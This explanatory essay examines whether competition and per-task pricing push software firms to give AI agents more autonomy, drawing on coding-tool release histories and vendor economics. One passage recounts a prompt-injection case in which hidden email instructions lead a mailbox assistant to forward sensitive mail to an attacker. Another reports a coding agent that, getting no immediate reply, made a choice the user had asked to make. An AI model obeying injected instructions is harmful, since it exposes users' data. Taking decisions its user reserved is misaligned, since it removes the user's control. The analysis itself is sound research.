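# Does competition push software firms to give AI agents more autonomy?

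## Software firms that rent AI models, and what it means to give an agent autonomy

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as running code, sending messages or changing database records. Businesses buy agents to answer customers, update sales records and repair servers. Many of the companies that sell these agents rent the models from a handful of providers instead of training their own, and their competitors can rent the same models.

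Software firms have been giving AI agents more autonomy, requiring a person's approval less often and allowing deeper access to customers' systems. Competition may be one reason. When every firm can rent a similar model, offering a more autonomous agent may be one of the few ways left to stand out. The people harmed by an agent's mistakes often had no part in setting it up, so it matters whether firms grant autonomy because their agents have proved reliable or because a rival granted it first.

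### The companies behind one support agent

SiriusXM, an American satellite-radio company, built its first generative AI support agent with Sierra, a firm that sells customer-service agents. Subscribers can ask it for help "rejiggering a radio", a phrase that an older chatbot would fail to interpret. Four parties are involved in the conversation.

Model providers train AI models and sell access to them. The providers working on the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Sierra is an application-layer firm: it sells software built on AI models that it mostly rents from others. Most application-layer firms sell their software by subscription over the internet ("software as a service", or SaaS). SiriusXM is the business customer, and the subscriber is SiriusXM's client.

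Sierra builds its agents from more than 15 models, according to its *Constellation of models*. These include models from frontier labs, open-weight models that anyone can download and run, and Sierra's own models, so the firm does not depend on one supplier. The business customer defines the agent's policies, tools and guardrails, and Sierra turns those into a working product. Sierra and the business customer therefore decide together how much the agent may do, and the subscriber has no say.

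Real supply chains have more parts than this. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, also includes companies that supply platforms for building agents and companies that supply the tools agents use. One company can also fill several roles at once. In May 2026 Anthropic launched ten ready-made finance agents for work that, as MK wrote in *AI agents are changing SaaS* (2026), had until recently needed a junior analyst or a dedicated SaaS product. An application-layer firm may therefore compete with its own supplier.

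### What an agent can reach, and when it has to ask

IMDA notes that experts have not agreed on a definition of an agent. Here, an agent means an AI system that can take actions by using tools, which are pieces of software the model can call. For example, a system that pays refunds is an agent, unlike a chatbot that only explains the refund policy.

Autonomy is how far an agent proceeds without a person approving or directing its steps. Vendors limit it mainly with approval prompts, where a person must confirm an action before the agent takes it. Under auto-approval, the agent acts without that confirmation, though an automated check may replace it.

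Permissions are the data an agent can reach and the actions its credentials allow, whether or not anyone approves each step. They carry a risk of their own. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) says that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote the paper with five other cyber-security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

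Autonomy and permissions vary separately, as four versions of a support agent show:

| | Has to ask first | Never asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Can only read** | Opens a subscriber's billing history once a support worker allows it | Answers billing questions all day from accounts it cannot alter |
| **Can change or delete** | Proposes deleting a duplicate account and waits for a yes | Cancels subscriptions and pays refunds by itself |

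Microsoft builds the same separation into Azure SRE Agent, a product that monitors and repairs systems running in the company's cloud. A "run mode" determines whether the agent asks before acting. A separate permission level, which Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* lists as either Reader or Privileged, determines what the agent can access and change. A Privileged agent in Review mode can restart a failing web application only after an administrator presses Approve. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards. A Reader agent in Autonomous mode can run health checks without asking, but it must request temporary access before it changes anything.

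A single agent can also have more autonomy for some actions than for others. In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on cloud infrastructure. The agent can send an email or post to a team's chat without approval, unless the customer adds a separate control.

Either limit can prevent a harm that the other would let through. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software-security guidance, describes an assistant that has access to a user's mailbox to summarise incoming mail. An attacker sends an email containing hidden instructions, and the assistant searches the inbox for sensitive information and forwards it to the attacker. Read-only credentials would have stopped the theft because the assistant could not have sent anything, and so would requiring the user to press "send" on every message. A firm that removes approval prompts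 but keeps permissions narrow takes a different risk from one that loosens both.

### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the scale used in later sections. It names each level after the role left to the user. The examples below apply the scale to one job, handling a queue of refund requests at a subscription company.

| Level | User's role | How the work divides | Refund requests |
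|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on demand | A worker handles each request and has the agent summarise the account |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over at any time | Worker and agent split the queue, and the worker edits the agent's drafts |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent works through the queue and asks how to treat long-standing subscribers |
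| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when stuck or before consequential actions | The agent pays small refunds and needs a yes for any above $100 |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch the logs and switch the agent off, nothing more | The agent pays every refund, and a manager reads the log |

Feng and colleagues' main argument is that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, separately from how capable it is. The same model with the same tools could therefore sit at any of the five levels. A developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple, well-bounded task. If capability alone determined autonomy, competition could not influence how much autonomy firms give their agents, because firms would have no choice to make.

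People were grading automation long before AI agents existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents by risk, adopts all five levels and traces such scales back to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely.

The scale is hard to apply to business software, partly because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. In a support product, that is the subscriber who wants the refund, and who shouldn't be the one to approve it. The person whose role matters is an employee of the business customer, so in the table's examples, the user is that employee.

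Level 5, the top level, is also very strict, since it leaves the user no control except an off-switch. The top step of IMDA's shorter, four-step version of the scale requires only that the agent need no approval while it works. An agent that never needs approval, but that a manager can pause and correct, reaches IMDA's top step but not level 5. A vendor that calls its product "fully autonomous" could mean either one.

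Levels 4 and 5 can also be closer in practice than in their definitions, because an approver who has stopped reading the requests is nearly an observer. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the open problems of level 4.

### The hypothesis and what would count against it

The argument that competition increases agents' autonomy and reduces safety has four steps: rivals can rent similar models, firms therefore look for other ways to stand out, buyers reward autonomy and broad access among other things, and safeguards fall behind.

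**Rivals can rent similar models.** Nearly all of the 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Firms also change suppliers. Intercom, a customer-service software company, ran the first version of its Fin agent on OpenAI's technology and the second on Anthropic's Claude. Fortune (2024) reported that no particular fault had prompted the change, and that Claude had done well in what Intercom called a "Torture Test". One of the leaders of Decagon, another vendor of support agents, told OpenAI that the company runs its own evaluations on each new model as soon as it comes out.

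The link would not hold if some firms had models that their rivals could not match by renting, and if the difference decided who won customers. Intercom is the best candidate. In 2026 it moved almost all of Fin's English-language chat and email conversations to Apex, a model it had custom-trained on its own data, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*. In benchmark figures that VentureBeat published, Apex resolved 73.1% of customers' issues without human help. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tied for second place at 71.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 69.6%. A two-point gap is small, but across the two million conversations that Fin handles each week, it comes to about 40,000 more that no employee has to finish. However, Intercom supplied the figures and wanted buyers to see the gap, and providers have since released stronger models to rent.

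Sierra's engineering gives a more modest reason for doubt, because it shows that rented models are close substitutes for many jobs but not interchangeable. When a model is overloaded, Sierra's software can move a task to another one, but only to one the firm has tested beforehand. Sierra's *Preserving agent behavior while serving LLMs reliably* explains that the software will not switch at all if the task needs something that only one model offers.

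**Firms therefore look for other ways to stand out.** The "therefore" needs testing, because software companies have always tried to distinguish themselves. They can also do so in many ways besides autonomy, such as price, data, connections to other programs or a trusted name. Vishal Singh, co-founder of the Indian startup Rayform AI, told MK that products which only wrap a narrow workflow in an interface are exposed, while those that own customer records, permissions and compliance work could survive. On that view, a firm might respond to the threat by holding more of its customers' data, without giving its agents more autonomy.

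The best evidence against a link between renting models and loosening approval requirements for agents would come from companies that train their own models. If they loosen approval at the same pace as companies that rent, shared access to models is not what drives the change. Intercom offers one hint of this, since it advertised Fin's resolution rate both when the agent ran on Claude and after it switched to Intercom's own model, Apex.

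**Buyers reward autonomy and broad access.** The resolution rate is some support for this, because it measures the share of issues that an agent settles without a person. An agent lowers its score when it hands a hard case to an employee, even if that was the right decision. The handoff may also cost the vendor revenue under outcome pricing, where the vendor charges for each task its agent completes rather than for each human user. Access is also a selling point. Sierra's *AI-powered customer service that resolves, retains, and converts* invites buyers to connect their systems of record, the databases that hold their official accounts and orders, so that the agent can take action.

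A high resolution rate does not prove high autonomy, though, because an agent with better information will resolve more questions even if its permissions and prompts don't change. The link between competition and autonomy would look weak if buyers paid as much for agents that ask before acting, if they bought agents with an autonomous mode and left it off, or if accuracy explained which vendors won contracts and autonomy added nothing to the explanation.

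**Safeguards fall behind** when an agent's autonomy and access grow and safety investment does not keep up. Safety investment is what a firm spends on testing, safeguards, monitoring and recovery to make agent errors rarer or less harmful. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* states the usual principle that higher levels of autonomy require more rigorous controls.

The other three links could hold without this one. A vendor that loses customers after every serious error has a reason to spend more on safety as its agents do more, and competition could strengthen that reason. If the firms with the most autonomous agents also spent the most on safeguards, or if harmful errors per action held steady while prompts disappeared, competition would still be raising autonomy, but the worrying part of the hypothesis would be wrong.

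### Other reasons autonomy might rise

Better models alone could explain much of the rise in autonomy. Sierra gives its agents more room to reason and use tools on some tasks, and reports that these tasks gain the most when frontier models improve. Feng and colleagues add that involving a person can worsen the result if the material is too complex for them to follow. If better models are the cause, autonomy should rise soon after new models appear, and just as much in tools that companies build for their own staff, where no vendor is competing for the sale.

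Users may also be tired of approval prompts. IMDA warns of alert fatigue, in which people who get too many requests stop giving them real attention. Tired users would ask vendors to remove the prompts, or switch them off themselves, no matter how many competitors the vendor had.

This explanation is hard to tell apart from the one about better models, because reviewers rarely reject anything when an agent is reliable or when they are too tired to check. Microsoft advises customers to watch their agent in Review mode for two to four weeks and then switch the actions they "consistently approve" to Autonomous. But IMDA warns that reviewers who rarely reject or change what an agent proposes may have stopped checking, and it suggests also looking at how quickly they respond.

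Finally, automated safeguards may have become good enough to replace approval prompts. Sierra says it can give its agents more freedom because components it calls "supervisors" enforce policies and check quality as the agent works. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale, but it recommends combining automated monitoring with human approval at important points. If safeguards explain the trend, we would expect firms to drop approval prompts only after the automated checks have been shown to work, starting with the actions those checks cover best.

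Competition could also work through all of these causes. A vendor with a better model, or with customers complaining about prompts, still has to decide how soon to loosen its controls, and a rival's launch may lead it to do so sooner. Separating the causes would require comparing firms that use the same model at the same time but face different amounts of competition.

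## How shared models and pay-per-task pricing reward autonomy

A product is a commodity when buyers see no difference between sellers' versions and so choose on price. AI models are only partly commodities. Abilities that were new a year ago are now cheap and widely available, but the newest still come from a handful of companies.

### How close models are to a commodity

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. Writing for the research group Epoch AI, they found that this cost had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

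The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about two-thirds in three months, and half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition and better technology lower the price. A software firm whose advantage came from being able to afford the newest ability would soon lose that advantage.

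The exact rate at which prices are falling is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate, a 5- to 10-fold fall each year. Benchmark scores are also an imperfect guide to what businesses pay for real work. Nils H. Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that prices are falling partly because investors are covering AI companies' losses. If so, some of the decline could reverse. But even a fivefold yearly fall would soon bring last year's best performance within a small firm's budget.

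Providers also respond to one another's prices. The news site Forkast reported that three frontier labs cut prices within 72 hours in September 2026. Anthropic cut by 75% what it charges when a model rereads text it has already processed, as long-running agents constantly do. It estimated savings of about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on jobs with many tools and a lot of context. Its basic rates stayed the same, so the discount went mainly to customers running agents.

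Open-weight models hold prices down too. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It inferred that companies would struggle to keep an advantage with a fixed level of capability, and would have to keep improving their models or excel at something else, such as integrations. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok considers the threat from open models smaller than it looks, because the labs' own models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance. Software firms that rent models benefit whether the lower prices come from open models or from the labs.

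Like Sierra, Intercom uses several models in one product, Fin. Fin has 15 to 20 components, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Each uses a model chosen for a particular job, such as checking an answer or enforcing a policy. Intercom replaced some of these models with its own while a frontier lab still supplied the one that wrote the answers.

One argument against calling models a commodity is that they come from few suppliers. Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index depend on three model families. A provider could keep its strongest model for itself or offer it only to chosen customers, and a firm left out could not catch up by paying more.

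Some application-layer firms have also stopped relying on models that everyone can rent. Cursor, a coding-tool company, has trained its own model, and Intercom has one called Apex. Apex beat the best rented models by an average of only two percentage points in the benchmark described earlier, but some customers may gain more. Intercom reports that one large gaming customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%, which cut its unresolved conversations by 22%.

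Apex is only a partial exception. According to The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026), Intercom built it from an open-weight model that it has not named. A rival could also start from an open model, though it would lack Intercom's record of support conversations. Intercom has also begun renting Apex to outside developers. Rivals can therefore rent similar models in most cases, and the exceptions come more from data than from an ability to build a model from scratch.

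### When the supplier becomes a competitor

Model providers also sell finished applications. On 30 January 2026, Anthropic released 11 open-source plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. According to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, one plug-in could review contracts, track compliance and sort non-disclosure agreements.

The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw legal database, fell nearly 18%. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) also reported falls of 14% at RELX, another legal analytics provider, and nearly 20% at LegalZoom. The S&P 500 software and services index lost $830 billion in market value over six straight days of declines, according to ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall*.

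The plug-ins cannot explain all of the fall, because a large fund of software shares had already dropped 15% in January, its worst month since 2008 (Axios, *The AI disruption in software is here*, 2026). Investors also disagreed about the danger. Some expected AI labs to sell specialised tools that would take customers from the software firms they supply, such as legal publishers. Others thought customers would stop buying software and use AI to write their own, a fear that Jose (2026), in *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade*, describes as central to the sell-off.

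Anthropic describes itself as a complement to software firms. Scott White, its head of product for enterprise, told Axios that Claude could increase the use of other companies' systems by displaying them inside its own interface. Even if usage rises, a software firm whose customers work through Claude may keep its subscription revenue for a time but lose direct contact with them, and so lose the chance to sell them its own agent.

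The software index lost more than 26% between late January and its lowest point in April. By 6 October it had recovered to its highest level since November 2025, after analysts raised their forecast for the sector's annual earnings growth from 13.8% to 20.6%. Rebecca Wettemann of the research firm Valoir told Jose that "the whole SaaSpocalypse didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some people on Wall Street expected. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management thought more data-centre capacity could make AI coding a bigger threat in the second half of 2027.

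The recovery was uneven. *أسهم شركات البرمجيات تنجو من تراجع الذكاء الاصطناعي* (Herbert, 2026), a Financial Times article that Al Bayan published in Arabic, reported that in late November the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were up 72% and 89% for the year. Salesforce and Adobe were down more than 30%, and Intuit was down 58%. Investors said that large customer bases and proprietary data would protect the stronger companies. But Thomson Reuters and RELX own some of the most valuable legal data, and their shares still fell sharply in February. The February prices are better evidence of how uncertain investors were than of which firms an AI lab could replace.

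### Thin margins

Renting models is expensive even as prices fall. Mature cloud software usually has a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, of around 70%, because each extra user adds little cost. But an AI product incurs a model charge every time someone uses it. The venture-capital firm Bessemer studied 20 fast-growing AI companies and found an average gross margin of about 25%, according to *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (Zhu, 2026), a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost.

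Growth can make the problem worse. Kuse, a startup whose AI product organises people's documents and notes, was adding at least 10,000 users a day in early 2026. Its founder tried to slow this growth because each new user received several dollars' worth of free use. Cursor's gross margin was −23% for the quarter ending in January 2026, according to its internal accounts, or about −31% including the model costs of free users.

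As the two Cursor figures suggest, a company's margin depends heavily on which costs it counts. Perplexity, an AI search company, reported a gross margin of about 60% for 2024 after classing some $33 million of computing and network costs, mostly for free and trial users, as research spending. Including them in the cost of sales would have made the margin negative. Some published figures rest on assumed margins. Tunguz (2026), in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?*, gives applications 40% of the AI industry's gross profit, but this assumes that they earn a 40% margin.

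A firm in this position can recover by switching to a cheaper model. The gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, fell from about 50% to −50% by June 2026 because of model costs. It turned positive again after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, according to *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). But rivals can adopt the same model and cut their prices, so to keep the gain, a firm needs a price that doesn't fall with its costs.

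### From charging per user to charging per task

Business software firms have traditionally charged for each employee who uses the product. Agents threaten that arrangement, because a customer whose agents do more of the work needs fewer employees. Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at Schroders, told Reuters this was one reason for the February sell-off. Suppose a customer has 100 support workers on Salesforce's plan at $125 per user per month, and agents let it cut 40 of them. Salesforce loses $5,000 a month unless it can charge for what the agents do.

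Some software firms now charge for the work their agents do. In May 2025, Salesforce introduced a charge of $0.10 for each action its Agentforce agents perform, such as updating a customer's record, alongside its existing charge of $2 per conversation (Salesforce, 2025). At these prices, replacing $5,000 in lost revenue would take 50,000 actions or 2,500 conversations. Intercom charges $0.99 for each case its Fin agent resolves.

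Vendors are mostly adding per-task charges alongside per-user plans rather than replacing those plans. Salesforce reported that thousands of organisations had used its per-conversation pricing by the time it introduced the charge per action. Yet its *Agentforce Pricing* still lists plans that give employees unlimited use of agents for a fixed monthly fee. It is hard to measure how widely each type of pricing is used because vendors publish price lists more readily than the share of customers on each plan.

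The way a vendor charges determines what it loses when a person steps in:

| Charge | List price | Effect of a person stepping in |
|---|---|---|
| Per user | Salesforce, from $125 a month | None directly, since revenue depends on the number of employees |
| Per action | Salesforce, $0.10 | The vendor earns nothing for an action that the person rejects or does instead |
| Per outcome | Intercom, $0.99 | The vendor earns nothing if the agent gives up the case, unless the customer planned the handoff |

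Outcome pricing also protects the vendor from falling model prices. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Lynch, an Intercom executive, said that charging according to the cost of the model leads to a discussion of how much profit the vendor should make. Charging for outcomes avoids or at least delays that discussion. O'Reilly, a colleague, added that buyers often know what it costs to have a person resolve a case, and they compare Fin's price with that.

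Software firms can most easily justify a price based on the cost of labour when their agent removes that labour. If an employee still has to read and approve every answer, the customer saves less and will pay less. As models get cheaper, the employee's time makes up a larger share of the cost. If approving a case takes $1 of staff time and the model costs 30 cents, the approval accounts for 77% of the total. Once the model costs 2 cents, the approval accounts for 98%, and removing it is the only large saving left.

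Under outcome pricing, revenue rises directly with the resolution rate. At Fin's list price and the weekly volume VentureBeat reported, each additional percentage point would bring in nearly $20,000 a week, or about $1 million a year. Intercom can raise the rate by making Fin more accurate or by giving it more access. Des Traynor, Intercom's cofounder, told AWS that Fin recommends connections to other software that would let it resolve more cases.

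The effect of this pricing depends on what counts as an outcome. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Intercom charges for its Fin agent when a customer confirms that an answer helped, but also when the customer leaves without asking for anything else. When a company uses Fin with another firm's support software, 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer counts as a resolution. Intercom therefore charges the same for a customer who gives up in frustration as for one who got what they needed, unless the system detects the frustration and passes the case to an employee.

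Intercom can charge for a resolution even after the customer has asked for a person. This happens when a business has set Fin to collect information before transferring someone and the customer stops replying without providing it. By contrast, Intercom earns nothing if Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies, but it earns $0.99 if Fin answers straight away and the customer never replies. That difference gives Intercom a small financial reason to prefer an agent that answers over one that checks first, though it doesn't prove that Intercom tunes Fin that way.

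Intercom loses revenue when Fin visibly fails. It does not charge if a customer asks for a person and gets one, or if a technical error stops Fin from finishing, and it cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. But it charges the full $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure that the business designed to end with a handoff to an employee. A business can therefore have a person make the final decision without reducing Intercom's revenue, although each handoff still lowers Fin's resolution rate.

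### When automating a case pays the vendor and destroys value

A fee for each case can reward harmful automation. In a hypothetical example, a company pays its vendor $0.99 for each case an agent settles, and each settled case saves $4 of staff time. In 5% of cases, the agent makes an error that costs $100, perhaps by cancelling the wrong account.

The expected harm is $5 a case, $1 more than the saving. Automating a case therefore loses $1 overall, since the fee only moves money from the company to the vendor. Now suppose the vendor has a loss share of 10%, meaning that it pays for a tenth of the harm. (The actual share depends partly on legal rules.) The vendor pays $0.50 a case on average and keeps $0.49 of its fee. The company saves $4, pays the $0.99 fee and bears the remaining $4.50 of harm, so it loses $1.49.

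If we ignore running costs, the vendor gains from automating whenever:

fee > loss share × error rate × loss per error

But automation is worthwhile overall only when:

staff time saved > error rate × loss per error

The example comes out differently at other error rates:

| Error rate | Vendor's gain or loss | Company's gain or loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +$0.79 | +$1.21 | +$2.00 |
| 3.5% | +$0.64 | −$0.14 | +$0.50 |
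| 5% | +$0.49 | −$1.49 | −$1.00 |
| 10% | −$0.01 | −$5.99 | −$6.00 |

Automation stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 4%, but the vendor keeps gaining until the rate reaches 9.9%. The two limits would meet if the vendor's share of the losses rose to just under 25%, which is also the fraction of the $4 saving that it takes as its fee. If the vendor bears the same fraction of the losses as it takes of the gains, both sides want to stop at the same error rate.

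A company that knew the error rate was 5% would either refuse to automate the case or demand a much lower price. So the harmful result can happen only if the company doesn't know the error rate or somebody else bears the harm.

Errors are easy to miss when a customer's silence counts as success. Intercom lets its clients look up every conversation they paid for, but reading them takes the staff time that the agent was supposed to save. Rare, expensive errors are the hardest to detect. If one case in a thousand contains a $5,000 error, the expected harm is $5 per case, but an employee who read 500 conversations would probably find no errors. Buyers have other ways to learn error rates, which a later section covers.

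Better information doesn't help if the harm falls on other people. Suppose that when the agent wrongly cancels an account, the vendor pays part of the loss and the subscriber bears the rest. The company now gains $3.01 a case and the vendor still gains $0.49, while subscribers lose $4.50 on average. The company and the vendor would both sign the contract even if they knew exactly how often the agent fails.

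The vendor's decision also depends on its running costs. At the 25% gross margin that Bessemer found, the vendor would have about $0.25 of its fee left after running costs. That is less than the $0.50 it expects to pay for errors, so it would leave the case to a person. At the 70% margin of mature cloud software, it would have $0.69 left and would automate the case. A model that is cheaper to run can therefore lead a vendor to automate more cases even if its agent is no more accurate.

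A monopolist could make the same choice, because the rule doesn't require a competitor. Competition has two opposite effects on the result. A price war reduces the reward for automating, and at a fee of $0.40 the vendor in the example would lose money on the case even with no running costs. But if buyers can compare resolution rates and can't see error rates, a vendor that holds back on doubtful cases may lose the whole contract to one that doesn't, which would cost it far more than $0.99.

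### Why a vendor might still hold back

Firms that rent the same models can compete on other things. *How AI Applications Earn Their Premium* (Erten, 2026), written for the venture-capital firm a16z, advises them to charge for expertise in the customer's field, deep integrations, reliable execution and information that is hard to get elsewhere. Not all of these favour caution, since deep integrations usually give an agent more access. But reliability gives vendors a reason to prevent errors, as long as buyers can tell which products are reliable.

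Some vendors already advertise restraint. Fin promotes Apex 2.0 as good at following a company's policies and "knowing when not to answer", with 16.5% fewer hallucinations than the first version. It also promises 8.6% more confirmed resolutions, in which the customer says the answer helped. This measure is harder to inflate than one that counts a customer's silence as a resolution, so a vendor that competed on confirmed resolutions alone would have much less to gain from customers who give up.

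Outcome pricing can also reward human review if reviewed cases still earn the fee. In the example, suppose an employee spends $1 worth of time checking each case and catches four out of five errors. Expected harm falls to $1, and the result is a gain of $2 in value, compared with a loss of $1 under full automation. A vendor that still received its $0.99 fee would make $0.89, almost twice what it made without review. If it received nothing for reviewed cases, it would prefer full automation. Intercom's decision to charge for planned handoffs may therefore affect the safety of its agents more than the size of its fee does.

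Losing the fee on visible failures is a much weaker deterrent. If the vendor in the example had to refund $0.99 for every error, it would lose about 5 cents a case, against $5 of expected harm. The risk of losing the customer is a larger deterrent. If the vendor paid these refunds and one error in a thousand also caused the customer to leave, it would stop automating these cases for customers worth more than about $8,800 in future profit. That threshold is not high for a large account, since a customer that sends Fin 10,000 billable cases a month pays $9,900 a month at the list price. The vendor would keep automating these cases for small accounts, or where the customer never traces the errors back to the agent.

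## Why coding tools stopped asking for approval

Coding tools provide the best record of when vendors loosened approval requirements, because the vendors publish dated release notes. A coding agent edits files and runs commands in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code, so a bad edit is usually easy to undo, but a bad command can be harder to reverse because it might delete a database or publish a password.

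### From an optional switch to the default

Early on, Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors built largely on rented models, let agents run commands without asking for approval. In December 2024, Cursor (2024) introduced an optional "Yolo Mode" that let its agent run terminal commands by itself. Windsurf was more cautious at first. It sorted commands into safe, ambiguous and dangerous ones and ran only the safe ones without asking, according to *Windsurf Wave 1* from Cognition, which now owns Windsurf. In February 2025, Windsurf added Turbo mode, an option to run every command, which Cognition's *Changelist* (2025) presents as a response to "community demand".

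GitHub, which Microsoft owns, relaxed its approval rules later. In March 2025, the agent in its Copilot coding assistant ran terminal commands only "with your permission" (GitHub, 2025). A year later, users of Microsoft's VS Code editor could turn off all approval requests by typing "/yolo" into the chat, though GitHub (2026) suggested also using a sandbox, which limits the files and websites a command can reach.

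VS Code then added a menu with three levels in March 2026. Under Default Approvals, the agent asks before running certain tools. Bypass Approvals removes those prompts. Under the third level, Autopilot, the agent also retries after errors and works until the task is complete, according to GitHub (2026). For Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot (Preview) for AI Prompts*, David Ramel had the agent research and write an article. Under Default Approvals, it stopped for permission nine times in one test and 13 in another. Ramel then told the agent that if it found several code repositories it could link to, it should stop and ask him. Under Bypass Approvals, it asked and waited. Under Autopilot, it asked, received no immediate answer, and chose two repositories itself. Besides skipping approval prompts, an agent on Autopilot can therefore make decisions that the user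 wanted to make.

In April 2026, GitHub added "Global Auto Approve" to Copilot for JetBrains, another family of code editors. This option approves every action, including destructive ones. GitHub warned users about the risk in its announcement but described no automated check.

All of these were options a user had to choose. AWS went further with its coding tool, Kiro, where Autopilot was already the default in December 2025, according to AWS's *Autopilot*. The default provides less autonomy than its name suggests. Kiro applies file edits immediately, but AWS's *Privacy and security* says it still asks before running any command the user hasn't marked as trusted.

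The word "default" also caused confusion in June 2026, when Techzine reported that VS Code 1.124 "enables Autopilot by default for all users". This probably means only that Autopilot now appears in everyone's menu, since users previously had to turn on a preview setting to see it. Neowin's *Microsoft releases Visual Studio Code 1.124 with smarter autonomous AI agents* describes Autopilot as one of several permission levels, and a separate setting controls which level new sessions start in.

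Between late March and late May 2026, three vendors released a different kind of auto-approval, in which a second AI model reviews the riskier actions before they run. Anthropic was first, with auto mode, an optional preview in its coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for its agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's feature. Cursor released a version also named Auto-review on 29 May. Cognition now has a similar option in Devin Desktop, the successor to Windsurf.

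Gomes and McPeak announced in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor was making its checked mode the default for new users immediately. One week earlier, Cursor had stopped offering new users a mode named "Ask Every Time", according to its *Run Modes*. New users can still get the same behaviour by leaving their list of trusted commands empty.

Anthropic took longer, extending auto mode to its cheaper Pro plan in May (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). On 14 August auto mode became the default for Claude Code users on individual and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In October Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would follow the next week.

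| Product | Seller | Option to run every command unasked | What new users start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Application-layer firm | December 2024 | Automated check, since May 2026 |
| Windsurf | Application-layer firm | February 2025 | Prompts for riskier commands, when Turbo mode launched |
| Copilot in VS Code | Microsoft | By March 2026 | Prompts |
| Kiro | AWS | Available if the user trusts all commands | Automatic file edits, prompts for commands |
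| Codex | Frontier lab | Before April 2026 | Prompts outside the sandbox, as of April 2026 |
| Claude Code | Frontier lab | By late 2025 | Automated check, since August 2026 |

Vendors in this group offered automatic approval of commands without any check only as an option. The two that stopped asking for approval by default replaced the prompt with an automated check.

Individual customers usually got the looser setting first. Windsurf launched Turbo mode only on individual plans. Anthropic kept auto mode opt-in for Enterprise customers and those using Claude Code through its API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. It planned to make auto mode the default for these customers within about a month.

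### How users supervised their agents before the change

Many users had stopped approving each action long before vendors changed the default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions from two sources. Claude Code provided whole sessions, which showed how people's habits changed with experience. Anthropic's public API, which other companies pay to use its models through, covered a wider range of products but provided only separate tool calls, meaning individual uses of a tool by an agent. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the data, so they had Claude classify it.

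At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action unless the user changed the setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them, while the share was over 40% among people who had reached 750 sessions. Anthropic attributes the rise to growing trust and to users adjusting the product to suit themselves. But some of the rise may have occurred because people who wanted more autonomy from the start were more likely to keep using the product. The data covered people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication was a heavy user who had averaged about five a day.

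Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping. Anthropic's explanation is that people who let the agent run interrupt when it goes wrong, which people who approve every step rarely need to do. Experienced users may also set harder tasks that need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* adds that even experienced users did not interrupt more than 90% of turns.

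Claude sometimes limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. An approval prompt is therefore only one way a person can end up making a decision.

The API data gives a rough picture of agents that other companies have built. Of the tool calls studied:

- 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.
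- 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, ranging from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex ones.
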